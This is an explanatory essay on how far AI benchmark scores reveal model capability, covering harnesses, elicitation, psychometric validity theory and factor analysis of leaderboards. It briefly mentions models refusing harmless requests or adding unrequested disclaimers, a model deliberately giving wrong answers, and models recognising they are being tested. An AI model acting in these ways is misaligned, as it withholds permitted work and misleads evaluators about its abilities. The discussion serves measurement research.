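# What a Benchmark Score Says About an AI Model's Abilities When the Answer Depends on Context

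## What a benchmark score is and what it is taken to show

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. A benchmark score summarises one model's results in one run, usually as the share of tasks it solved. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model. Customers, researchers and governments use them to judge what the model can do or how dangerous it might be, and according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), these judgements shape decisions about which systems to adopt and which research to pursue. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, asked how far scores can be read this way. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. If a model scores 60% on it, can the model resolve 60% of the issues that real projects face?

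METR found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the benchmark's automated tests. But it did not conclude that the models lacked the ability to write acceptable fixes. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thought better prompting would probably have fixed many of the faults. The 60% score may therefore overstate how much useful work a model would do and understate what it could do in a better set-up.

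A model's ability, or capability, is what it can do across a stated range of tasks and conditions. Context is everything outside the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) that can change its result, including the wording of the prompt, the computing budget, the person using the model and what is at stake. Readers have to infer a model's ability from its score, and the right inference depends on the context.

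### How evaluators produce a score

An evaluation starts with a choice of items. In SWE-bench Verified, according to Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and collects their results, each item is an issue that programmers have already fixed. The model receives a description of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch. GPQA-Diamond, another common benchmark, consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Evaluators do not always run every item. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified items when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of computing infrastructure problems.

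Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the choices involved in producing a benchmark score, including the prompt and the temperature, a setting for how much randomness goes into the model's output. Epoch AI looked at four code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and found that each used different wording around the same questions. Their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread could be chance, since the benchmark has only 198 questions and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

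The harness affects scores more when a task takes many steps. A harness (many papers say scaffold) is the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory and controls when it has to stop. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15%. The programming interface used to reach the model can also affect the score. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks.

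A benchmark score also depends on how much reasoning and how many attempts the model is allowed. Many current models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they generate before they answer. More effort usually improves the result but costs more. Evaluators also decide how many attempts to allow. Under a rule called pass@k, an item counts as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves an item in 30% of independent attempts, the same model has an 83% chance of solving it under pass@5.

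A grader marks the output. For GPQA-Diamond, the grader is a short program that looks for a letter from A to D. For SWE-bench Verified, it is two sets of software tests, one to check that the fault is gone and one to check that nothing else has broken. A second language model with a marking guide often grades free-form answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to check the second model's marks against human marks on a sample.

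The last step turns the marks into one number, which involves more choices than taking an average. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, first rescaling scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, a raw 60% becomes about 47%. It also corrects for known faulty items. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the items in its first three tiers, so a raw 40% there becomes about 70%. If a model has several runs, for instance at different reasoning efforts, Epoch AI keeps the highest score. All of this is defensible for an index that aims to measure the upper end of what models can do, but a reader who sees only the final figure cannot recover the original run's result.

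### Four readings of the number

In the narrowest sense, a benchmark score records that a particular model, run with a particular harness, budget and grader, solved, say, 300 of 500 items. That is hard to dispute if the logs are in order. Most readers infer more from the score, and even a small inference beyond the run changes the statistics. NIST's *New Report*, a notice that the US standards agency published in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a claim about similar questions has to account for chance in which ones were included in the set.

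A second reading treats the score as a property of the model, as when people say that one model is better at coding than another because it ranks higher in a table. A third treats it as a property of the whole system, meaning the model together with its harness and settings. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that published scores are usually listed under the model's name alone, although the harness contributed to them. They argue that only this third reading, of those in common use, is well defined. That seems right for a customer who installs exactly the system that the evaluators tested, but it helps less when the customer uses a different harness.

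The gap between these two readings can be very wide. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) gives 62.7% and 99.9% as the best results of a single model under two harnesses. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses the lower figure to compare models through a common interface, and the higher one to show how the model performs with the memory features its developer built for it.

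The fourth reading is a forecast of use or harm. METR's question falls under this reading, as does a safety decision that rests on a score, for example when a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches some level of dangerous ability. A forecast has to hold for people, tasks and stakes that were not part of the test, and often for another kind of system, such as an agent. An agent is a model in a harness that acts through tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that a bare model's answers reveal how an agent will behave, and calls this assumption strong and unsubstantiated.

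### Ability, difficulty and context in one equation

Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities in people, has a standard way to separate a test-taker from a test. An item response model gives the chance that somebody solves an item from two unobserved numbers, the person's ability and the item's difficulty. The simplest version is the Rasch model. Adding one term for context gives

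log-odds of success = ability − difficulty + context effect.

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts log-odds back to a probability.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this form for coding agents. TheQuantity σ(θ_m + θ_s − β_j) is the chance that a language model m in a scaffold s solves task j, where θ_m and θ_s are the abilities of the model and the scaffold and β_j is the difficulty of the task. The context term here, θ_s, covers only the scaffold, while the one in the equation above can also cover everything else in the setting.

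Now suppose every item has difficulty 0. Model A has ability 1, and its developer tests it in a neutral setting, where the context effect is 0. Its log-odds are 1, so its expected score is 73%. Model B has ability 2, but its evaluators test it in a setting where the context effect is −1, perhaps because of a clumsy harness or a tight budget. Its log-odds are 2 − 1 = 1, so its expected score is also 73%.

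| | Neutral setting (effect 0) | Costly setting (effect −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 1) | 73% | 50% |
| Model B (ability 2) | 88% | 73% |

Nobody could tell the two models apart from the published scores. Move B to the neutral setting and it reaches 88%.

Adding more items to a benchmark would not separate a model's ability from the effect of context. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, explain why using classical test theory, an older theory that most benchmarks implicitly rely on. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. The error has a mean of zero, so it shrinks as the test gets longer. But a context effect pushes in the same direction on item after item, so running 5,000 items in the setting that gives 73% would only estimate that figure more precisely. In the equation, adding any amount to the ability and subtracting the same amount from the context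 effect leaves every predicted score unchanged, which is why statisticians would call the two quantities unidentifiable.

To separate ability from the effect of question wording, Jo and Wilson describe assuming that the shifts caused by wording average to zero over all the natural ways to phrase a question, so that averaging over phrasings leaves ability. The assumption is reasonable enough, but a typical benchmark contains only one phrasing of each question, so there is nothing to average. A researcher can also leave ability and context combined. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) treats each pairing of a model with a test condition as a separate test-taker. The estimate is then the sum of ability and context, which can be determined from a score, and it describes the combined system.

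The equation makes an important simplification by subtracting the same point from every model's score, so B stays ahead of A as long as both are tested in the same setting. Real harnesses may suit some models better than others. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a harness that makes the model check its own work, which should help a model that is often confidently wrong more than a cautious one. In that case, testing both models in the same setting no longer guarantees the right order. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, therefore add separate terms for the fit between model and harness, between model and task, and between harness and task.

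Because the curve relating ability to score is S-shaped, the same change in setting affects models' scores by different amounts. The less favorable setting lowers model A's score by 23 percentage points and model B's by 15, but it would lower the score of a model with ability 5 by only about one, from 99.3% to 98.2%. A small gap near the top of a benchmark can therefore correspond to a large difference in ability or in context. The post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a score as a measurement of ability with an error bar whose width depends on the model's position on the curve.

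### Reliability, validity, calibration and elicitation

Reliability is how far a score or ranking would stay the same if evaluators repeated the measurement under comparable conditions. It depends on what one wants to conclude. Hardy and colleagues note that an evaluation can reliably rank complete systems but still be a poor guide to how the models inside them rank. A reliable score can also be an incorrect measure of ability. For example, Model B could score 73% on every repeat in the costly setting, and that score would still differ from its ability by one percentage point.

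Validity concerns how a score is interpreted. Test theorists use the term "construct" for the unobserved quality a test is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of that quality. Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts some result outside the test. A score can be valid for one purpose and not for another, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without naming the claim its score is meant to support.

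A forecast is calibrated when its predicted rates match the observed rates. If a calibrated item response model gives an AI model a 73% chance of success on each of a thousand new tasks, the AI model should solve about 730 of them. A forecast can be calibrated without explaining the AI model's ability. If real projects consistently accepted half of the patches that passed a benchmark's tests, halving the benchmark score would give a calibrated forecast of acceptance, even if nobody knew whether the rejections were due to the model or its set-up.

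Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. In the equation, it raises the context effect. The International Network's guidance warns that evaluators who do too little elicitation miss abilities the model has. If they tune their prompts on the same items that produce the final result, they may fit the quirks of those items and report too high a score. The guidance suggests using two to five items for first experiments, then roughly 70 to 80% of the set for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final run, with no overlap. The right amount of elicitation depends on the question. Someone worried about misuse wants to know what a determined user could get out of the model, while an employer may care more about how it performs in everyday work.

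### Evidence that can separate ability from context

A single score gives only the sum of ability and context, so separating them takes further evidence. The most direct method is an experiment that changes the setting while keeping the model fixed, or one that varies model and harness independently on the same tasks, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does. Statistical studies can estimate ability and context separately from existing score tables if the same models appear in several harnesses. These studies work best when evaluators publish the result for every item, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) urges. Validity studies check whether benchmarks that share a label, such as "reasoning", rank models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels, as they should if the label names a real ability. Records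 of how long skilled people need for each task provide a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the models' own results. Research on the inside of models can show whether a model solved an item by the intended route or recognised that it was being tested. Randomized trials compare people who have access to a model with people who do not, which measures the gain from access but not how much of it is due to the model and how much to the user. Expert review and records from released systems let evaluators compare test results with how well the model does in practice. Experts' estimates of risk cannot separate ability from context by themselves, because the experts start from the same scores and must use their own judgement to convert them into risk.

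## What validity theory requires before a score counts as a measure of ability

Separating ability from context only makes sense if the score reflects an ability. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what it takes for a test score to measure something, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their answers. Before any of that theory applies, the grader has to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones.

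### Faulty items

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro to other developers after finding design faults and leaked items in SWE-bench Verified. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

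An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

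The faults can raise or lower scores. Some tests require details that the prompt never mentions, so they reject code that works. Some prompts leave out requirements or point towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. If about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have benefited from lax tests, guessed the unstated requirements or remembered the original fix, and we can't tell which from the score. The estimate that 30% of tasks are broken could also be too low, because the reviewers only looked at tasks that the filter had flagged.

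Benchmarks outside coding also have this problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a preprint that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks. A better harness or prompt would not fix such tasks, and even after they were fixed, what they measure would still be an open question.

### Four accounts of validity

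*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses cases where a tester has no clear outcome to check a score against. An employer can test applicants with blocks without caring about blocks, as long as the score predicts something the employer does care about. There is no comparable outcome for anxiety. Suppose scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam (0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one). The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if somebody says the test measures proneness to anxiety, one can object that it might measure academic ambition instead.

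More findings can help settle the matter. In Cronbach and Meehl's imagined case, the test also correlates at 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. That pattern fits anxiety but not ambition. Cronbach and Meehl used the term nomological (law-like) network for the relations that a theory predicts, and a construct gets its meaning from its place in that network. For mathematics, the theory might predict that models which do well at algebra also do well at geometry, that their results fall as problems need more steps, and that their scores are only weakly related to tact. Each prediction that holds adds support for the claim that a model can do mathematics.

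In 1989, Samuel Messick treated validity as a matter of how a test's scores are used, rather than a property of the test itself. He held that background assumptions, related evidence and even the ethical consequences of using a score all bear on whether an interpretation of it is justified (Freiesleben, 2026, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*). On this view, the same mathematics score might justify choosing a model as a homework helper but not as the sole marker of a final exam, where an error could deprive a pupil of a university place.

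Michael Kane later turned this into an explicit argument with separate steps. For a mathematics benchmark, the first step goes from the model's answers to a score, and the second from that score to expected results on similar problems. The third extends those results to the mathematics a user needs, and the fourth goes to a decision, such as letting the model mark homework. Each step rests on a checkable assumption, and the argument fails if any step does.

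Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. On this view, researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes. In *Validity and Truth*, they call a test valid if and only if the sentence "scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true. A test can therefore be valid before anyone has evidence that it is, or invalid despite a lot of evidence for its validity.

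The accounts can disagree about a single set of scores. Suppose forty models take a mathematics benchmark. Their scores correlate strongly with their scores on two other mathematics benchmarks and hardly at all with their scores on tests of social judgement. But the problems and answers from all three mathematics benchmarks had leaked into the training data, and the models differ mainly in how many answers they retained. Nobody has noticed the leak, and a school wants to use the top model to mark homework.

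| Account | What "this model can do mathematics" requires | Verdict before anybody finds the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | The scores relate to other measures as a theory of mathematical ability predicts | Supported so far |
| Messick | Evidence and likely consequences justify the intended use of the score | Unjustified for marking homework, which nobody has studied |
| Kane | Evidence backs every step from the answers to the decision | Incomplete, because nobody has tried new problems |
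| Borsboom and colleagues | Mathematical ability exists, and differences in it cause the differences in scores | False |

Only the causal definition gives the right answer from the start, but it gives the school no way to discover the leak. The other three depend on someone thinking of the right check, which here would be testing with new problems.

Researchers have run that check on GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note that models scored significantly lower on a new set of similar questions, probably because the originals had leaked. They still consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but are more doubtful that it measures logical reasoning in general. They also use the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show how a score can fail to generalize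 to other problems even without a leak. Contestants sit the AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good result there would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

### Choosing an account for language models

Freiesleben compares these accounts and recommends Cronbach and Meehl's for research on language models. His main objection to the causal account is that it requires abilities to exist inside the model. Human reasoning plausibly depends on biological and cognitive mechanisms, but it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have an internal attribute called "reasoning", beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers have traced mechanisms inside models for narrow tasks such as addition, but he finds no convincing equivalent for reasoning. He also thinks it would be too strict to stop speaking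 of model abilities altogether, since such talk helps people describe and predict what models do.

He objects that Messick and Kane offer little help in saying what the construct is. But Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. The accounts may therefore be less opposed than they look, and some theorists treat them as complementary.

The case against the causal account seems stronger for broad claims than for narrow ones. If researchers can show which mechanism in a model produces its sums, they can test the causal claim that a benchmark measures the model's ability to add. The claim that the model can do mathematics also covers proofs, geometry, word problems and much else, and nobody has identified a comparable mechanism for all of these.

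Freiesleben proposes that researchers draw up the network before they write any items. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence. They would check that the items represent the task and that two independent benchmarks for the same task agree. If the score is meant to stand in for a practical skill, such as filling in tax forms, they would also check that it correlates with that skill. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the task scores. Finally, they would test whether this score correlates with abilities that the theory links to reasoning, such as working memory, and not with abilities that it treats as separate, such as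 emotional intelligence.

Psychometricians call a construct reflective if it causes the answers people give, and formative if its components define it. A weighted average is formative, so the causal definition of validity doesn't fit it, because an average does not cause the numbers that go into it. Somebody also has to justify the weights. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, illustrate this with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. It has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much in a simple average over all questions. A developer could raise a model's average by training it on legal questions, but calling this an increase in general intelligence would be absurd.

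Correlations between benchmarks are also hard to interpret. Sühr and colleagues imagine a new test of general intelligence whose makers point out that models with high scores on other benchmarks also do well on theirs. Model size and the amount of training data might fully explain the agreement. If the older benchmarks never measured intelligence, agreement with them would even be evidence against the new test. Borsboom and colleagues wrote in 2004 that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that if an ability does cause the scores, the predicted correlations should appear, so checking them is at least a necessary test. It is necessary but not sufficient, because the forty models with the leaked answers would pass it.

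When the predicted correlations fail to appear, the cause is hard to identify. Cronbach and Meehl noted that if two tests of one construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct. Freiesleben suggests doubting the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. He accepts that a theory of human abilities may need revision for language models. But a researcher who always blames the benchmark would never find out that the human theory does not fit these models.

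Psychology offers AI researchers few good examples of this. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against such networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### What it means for a model to have a capability

The causal account requires an ability to exist, and the other accounts need at least some idea of what "ability" means. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose a definition in *What is it for a machine learning model to have a capability?* (2024). Roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when trying to do it.

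Philosophers have long analysed human abilities in this conditional way. A golfer who misses one short putt may still be able to sink short putts, and a beginner who holes one from twenty metres may not be able to do it again. Similarly, a single answer, right or wrong, does not settle whether a model can do mathematics. A model that scores zero because the grader could not read its answer format may still have the ability. The definition does not specify what inside the model produces the success, so it fits more easily with Cronbach and Meehl's similar account of a construct, in which people who have the attribute will, in a certain situation, act in a certain way with a stated probability.

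It is unclear what "trying" could mean for a language model. If a model tries to solve a problem whenever the prompt asks it to, then a model that misreads the prompt, or deliberately gives wrong answers, counts as having tried and failed. Another option is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the task, so that its outputs are aimed at success. Sühr and colleagues mention this sort of fine-tuning as a way to put different models on an equal footing before a test. But the extra training can also teach the model how to do the task. If a model solves integrals only after training on a thousand worked examples, the result may show that it could learn integration, not that it could do it before.

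A claim that a model can do a task "reliably" should specify a success rate and a range of conditions. Bean and colleagues describe a study of dangerous capabilities in which repeated trials showed that the highest scores came from outputs the models rarely produced. The models could solve the tasks but were unlikely to on any given attempt. Whether such rare success counts as a capability depends on how many attempts the user can make.

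An old objection to defining human ability as what a person would do if they tried concerns people who cannot try. A woman in a coma would raise her arm if she tried, but it sounds wrong to say that she is able to raise it. The same problem arises with a model whose developer has trained it to refuse every mathematics question. It would succeed if it tried, so it has the capability under this definition. A pupil who wants help with homework would disagree that the model is capable, but the definition is useful to a safety evaluator because somebody might later remove the refusals.

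The definition can also be too broad because it does not restrict how a model succeeds. A model that has memorised the answers to a thousand problems would reliably solve them if it tried. To deny that it can do mathematics, one has to specify that the capability covers unseen problems, and how different these may be from the familiar ones. On Borsboom and colleagues' account, memorised answers would undermine the score as a measure of mathematical ability even on a narrow range of problems, because that ability would not have produced the score.

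### Measurement invariance

So far the claim has concerned one model. Most people who look at benchmark scores want to compare models with each other or with people, and a comparison needs an additional condition. Psychometricians call it measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues give the definition that Meredith published in 1993. A set of scores X is measurement invariant with respect to a group g if

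F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every score, every level y of the attribute and every group. Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for the attribute, and F for the distribution of scores. Among test-takers with the same level of the attribute, knowing which group someone belongs to should tell you nothing more about their score.

A simple model shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the answer to item i is

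X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i,

where α_i is a baseline, ε_i is noise and λ_i, the loading, is how strongly the answer depends on the attribute. Let the baseline be 0 in two groups, but let the loading be 0.60 in one and 0.25 in the other. Two test-takers who are both one standard deviation above average on the attribute then have expected answers of 0.60 and 0.25, although the attribute does not differ between them at all. And to reach 0.60, somebody in the second group would have to be 2.4 standard deviations above average. Equal loadings alone would not be enough to compare averages either, because the baselines might differ.

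Sühr and colleagues found these two loadings when they compared people with a language model on a questionnaire about the Big Five, a standard set of five personality traits. One item, meant to indicate open-mindedness, asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In an earlier sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6% of the variation.

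This example covers one item and one old model. Sühr and colleagues treat a hundred runs of that model as if they were a hundred people, which they admit is open to dispute. They also had to drop 18 of the questionnaire's items because the answers to them never varied. Still, the example shows why similar averages prove little. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's average scores lie between about 2.9 and 3.7, depending on the trait. A model that picks the same option every time can also score near the middle, because the scoring reverses some of the items.

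A questionnaire can be internally reliable and still fail to match a model's behavior, even when its items are designed for language models rather than based on human traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models 300 new items, 30 times each, about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers formed five consistent traits and did very well on the usual checks of internal reliability. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' actual replies. The correlation between the models' self-reports and people's ratings averaged only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

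The raters' ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with those of three AI judges, so the raters were not just guessing. Verbosity was a partial exception to the gap, at 0.40, but that figure is uncertain because there were only 25 models. A questionnaire made for language models can therefore be highly consistent but only weakly related to their behaviour.

Invariance can also fail between two language models. An item may be harder for one model than for another of equal mathematical ability, for instance because only one of them has seen similar items in training, or because the harness suits only one of them. Sühr and colleagues therefore think no one can assume invariance, even among language models. But they accept that benchmarks can rank models without measuring an attribute. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, accuracy changed a good deal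 but the order of the models stayed largely the same. However, this stability seems to depend on the models sharing the same training data. Competing companies rarely train on the same data, so the finding gives only limited support for using benchmarks to rank their products.

### What benchmark papers report about validity

Bean and colleagues reviewed how far benchmark developers address these requirements. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 experts, each working in their own field, read the remaining articles and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

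The reviewers filled in a 21-item questionnaire for each article, covering the phenomenon the benchmark was supposed to measure, the task, the metric (the rule for scoring answers) and the article's claims. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A second reviewer also coded 46 randomly chosen articles. Agreement between the two reviewers averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages depend partly on who did the coding.

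Most articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged almost half of the definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available data. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% presented evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

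The 53.4% is the share of benchmarks whose authors, in the reviewers' judgment, "present their own assessment of the validity of their benchmark". That assessment could be as little as a suggestion that the design captures users' intentions better than earlier ones. The figure doesn't show that the evidence was good, or that it included the correlations or causal tests that validity theorists ask for. Comparisons with practice were much rarer. The coding records show only 23 benchmarks whose authors compared the results with those from a separate, more realistic setting. Another 119 counted as realistic in themselves.

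The 16.0% figure does not mean that the other 84% reported false differences between models. A gap of 30 percentage points on a thousand items is unlikely to be chance, even if no one calculated an interval. But without an interval, readers have to work out for themselves which smaller gaps to trust.

A review of papers can establish what authors wrote, but not whether the scores are valid. A benchmark may measure mathematical ability quite well even if its paper never discusses validity, and a paper may discuss validity carefully even though half the models have memorised the benchmark's items. A review's findings also depend on which papers it includes. Bean and colleagues note that they may have missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that developers now cite most. The articles they reviewed also end in 2024, before many current agent benchmarks appeared.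 Caban reviewed 55 papers on evaluating agents, published between 2022 and 2026, and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. He selected papers to cover known kinds of failure, so this share is not an estimate for the field.

Researchers need the models' answers to individual items to check the scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a version designed to be harder. The newer models still scored markedly higher. They may be more capable, or they may have seen more of the questions in training, and the averages fit both explanations. The paper also presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, which researchers can use to look for faulty questions and for items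 whose response patterns differ from the rest of their benchmark.

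## Statistical studies of score tables: whether one general ability explains the scores

Leaderboards list the scores of hundreds of models on a dozen or more benchmarks. If these scores are put in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. If one general ability explains this pattern, a single number could summarise most of what benchmarks measure, and many new benchmarks would add little. But models also differ in size, age and training, and any of these could make scores rise together.

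### How factor analysis works

Psychologists developed factor analysis to explain the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved variables, or latent factors. The analysis first standardises each benchmark, so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a single factor, it then assumes that

score of model m on benchmark b = λ_b f_m + e_mb.

Here f_m is the model's position on the factor, and λ_b is the benchmark's loading on it. The error e_mb covers everything specific to that model on that benchmark, including chance.

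Suppose three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so the three correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. A researcher starts with the correlations and looks for the loadings that best reproduce them.

Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, here 81%, 64% and 49%. The factor therefore explains 65% of the total variance in the table, but it explains 100% of the shared variance because nothing else connects the three benchmarks. Some studies report the percentage of total variance and others the percentage of shared variance, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

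The researcher also has to decide how many factors to keep. Each possible factor has an eigenvalue, which measures the variance it captures in units of one benchmark's variance. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis, which is usually stricter, generates random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random tables.

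These results don't show what a factor represents. Suppose one older model scores 40 on a mathematics test and 50 on a coding test, and another scores 50 and 40. Two newer models score 80 and 90, and 90 and 80. The correlation between the tests across all four models is 0.88, high enough to strongly suggest a general ability, but the factor mostly separates new models from old ones. Within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding.

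### The evidence for one scale

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests. They found a mean correlation of 0.73 between tests and a general factor that correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters, according to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026). In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman described a similar pattern in human intelligence tests. The title of Ilić and Gignac's paper left open whether their factor indicated "artificial general intelligence or achievement".

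Other tables give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among the benchmarks in its collection.

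A model's average score can also predict its scores on benchmarks left out of that average. Zhu hid the scores on four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, one benchmark at a time, and predicted them from each model's average on the eleven other benchmarks in the table. The average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ordinary factor analysis needs a fairly complete table, but evaluators have run most models on only a few benchmarks. Old benchmarks are too easy to separate new models, and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to put all of them on one scale. Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 scores, which would fill less than a fifth of the table. They assumed that

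score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch model. The slope α_b is small for a benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty, so that scores on it rise gradually, and large for one whose tasks are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

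Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts a score of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring all such predictions as close as possible to the recorded scores. Models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the method can compare models that have no benchmark in common. The formula only uses differences between capability and difficulty, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning.

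The formula fits the data well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² (the share of variance that the predictions explain) was 0.81. The method had already used those scores in its estimates, so this figure is weak evidence of how well it forecasts. A better check used a measure from outside the table. In models held back for validation, estimated capability predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) with an R² of 0.85.

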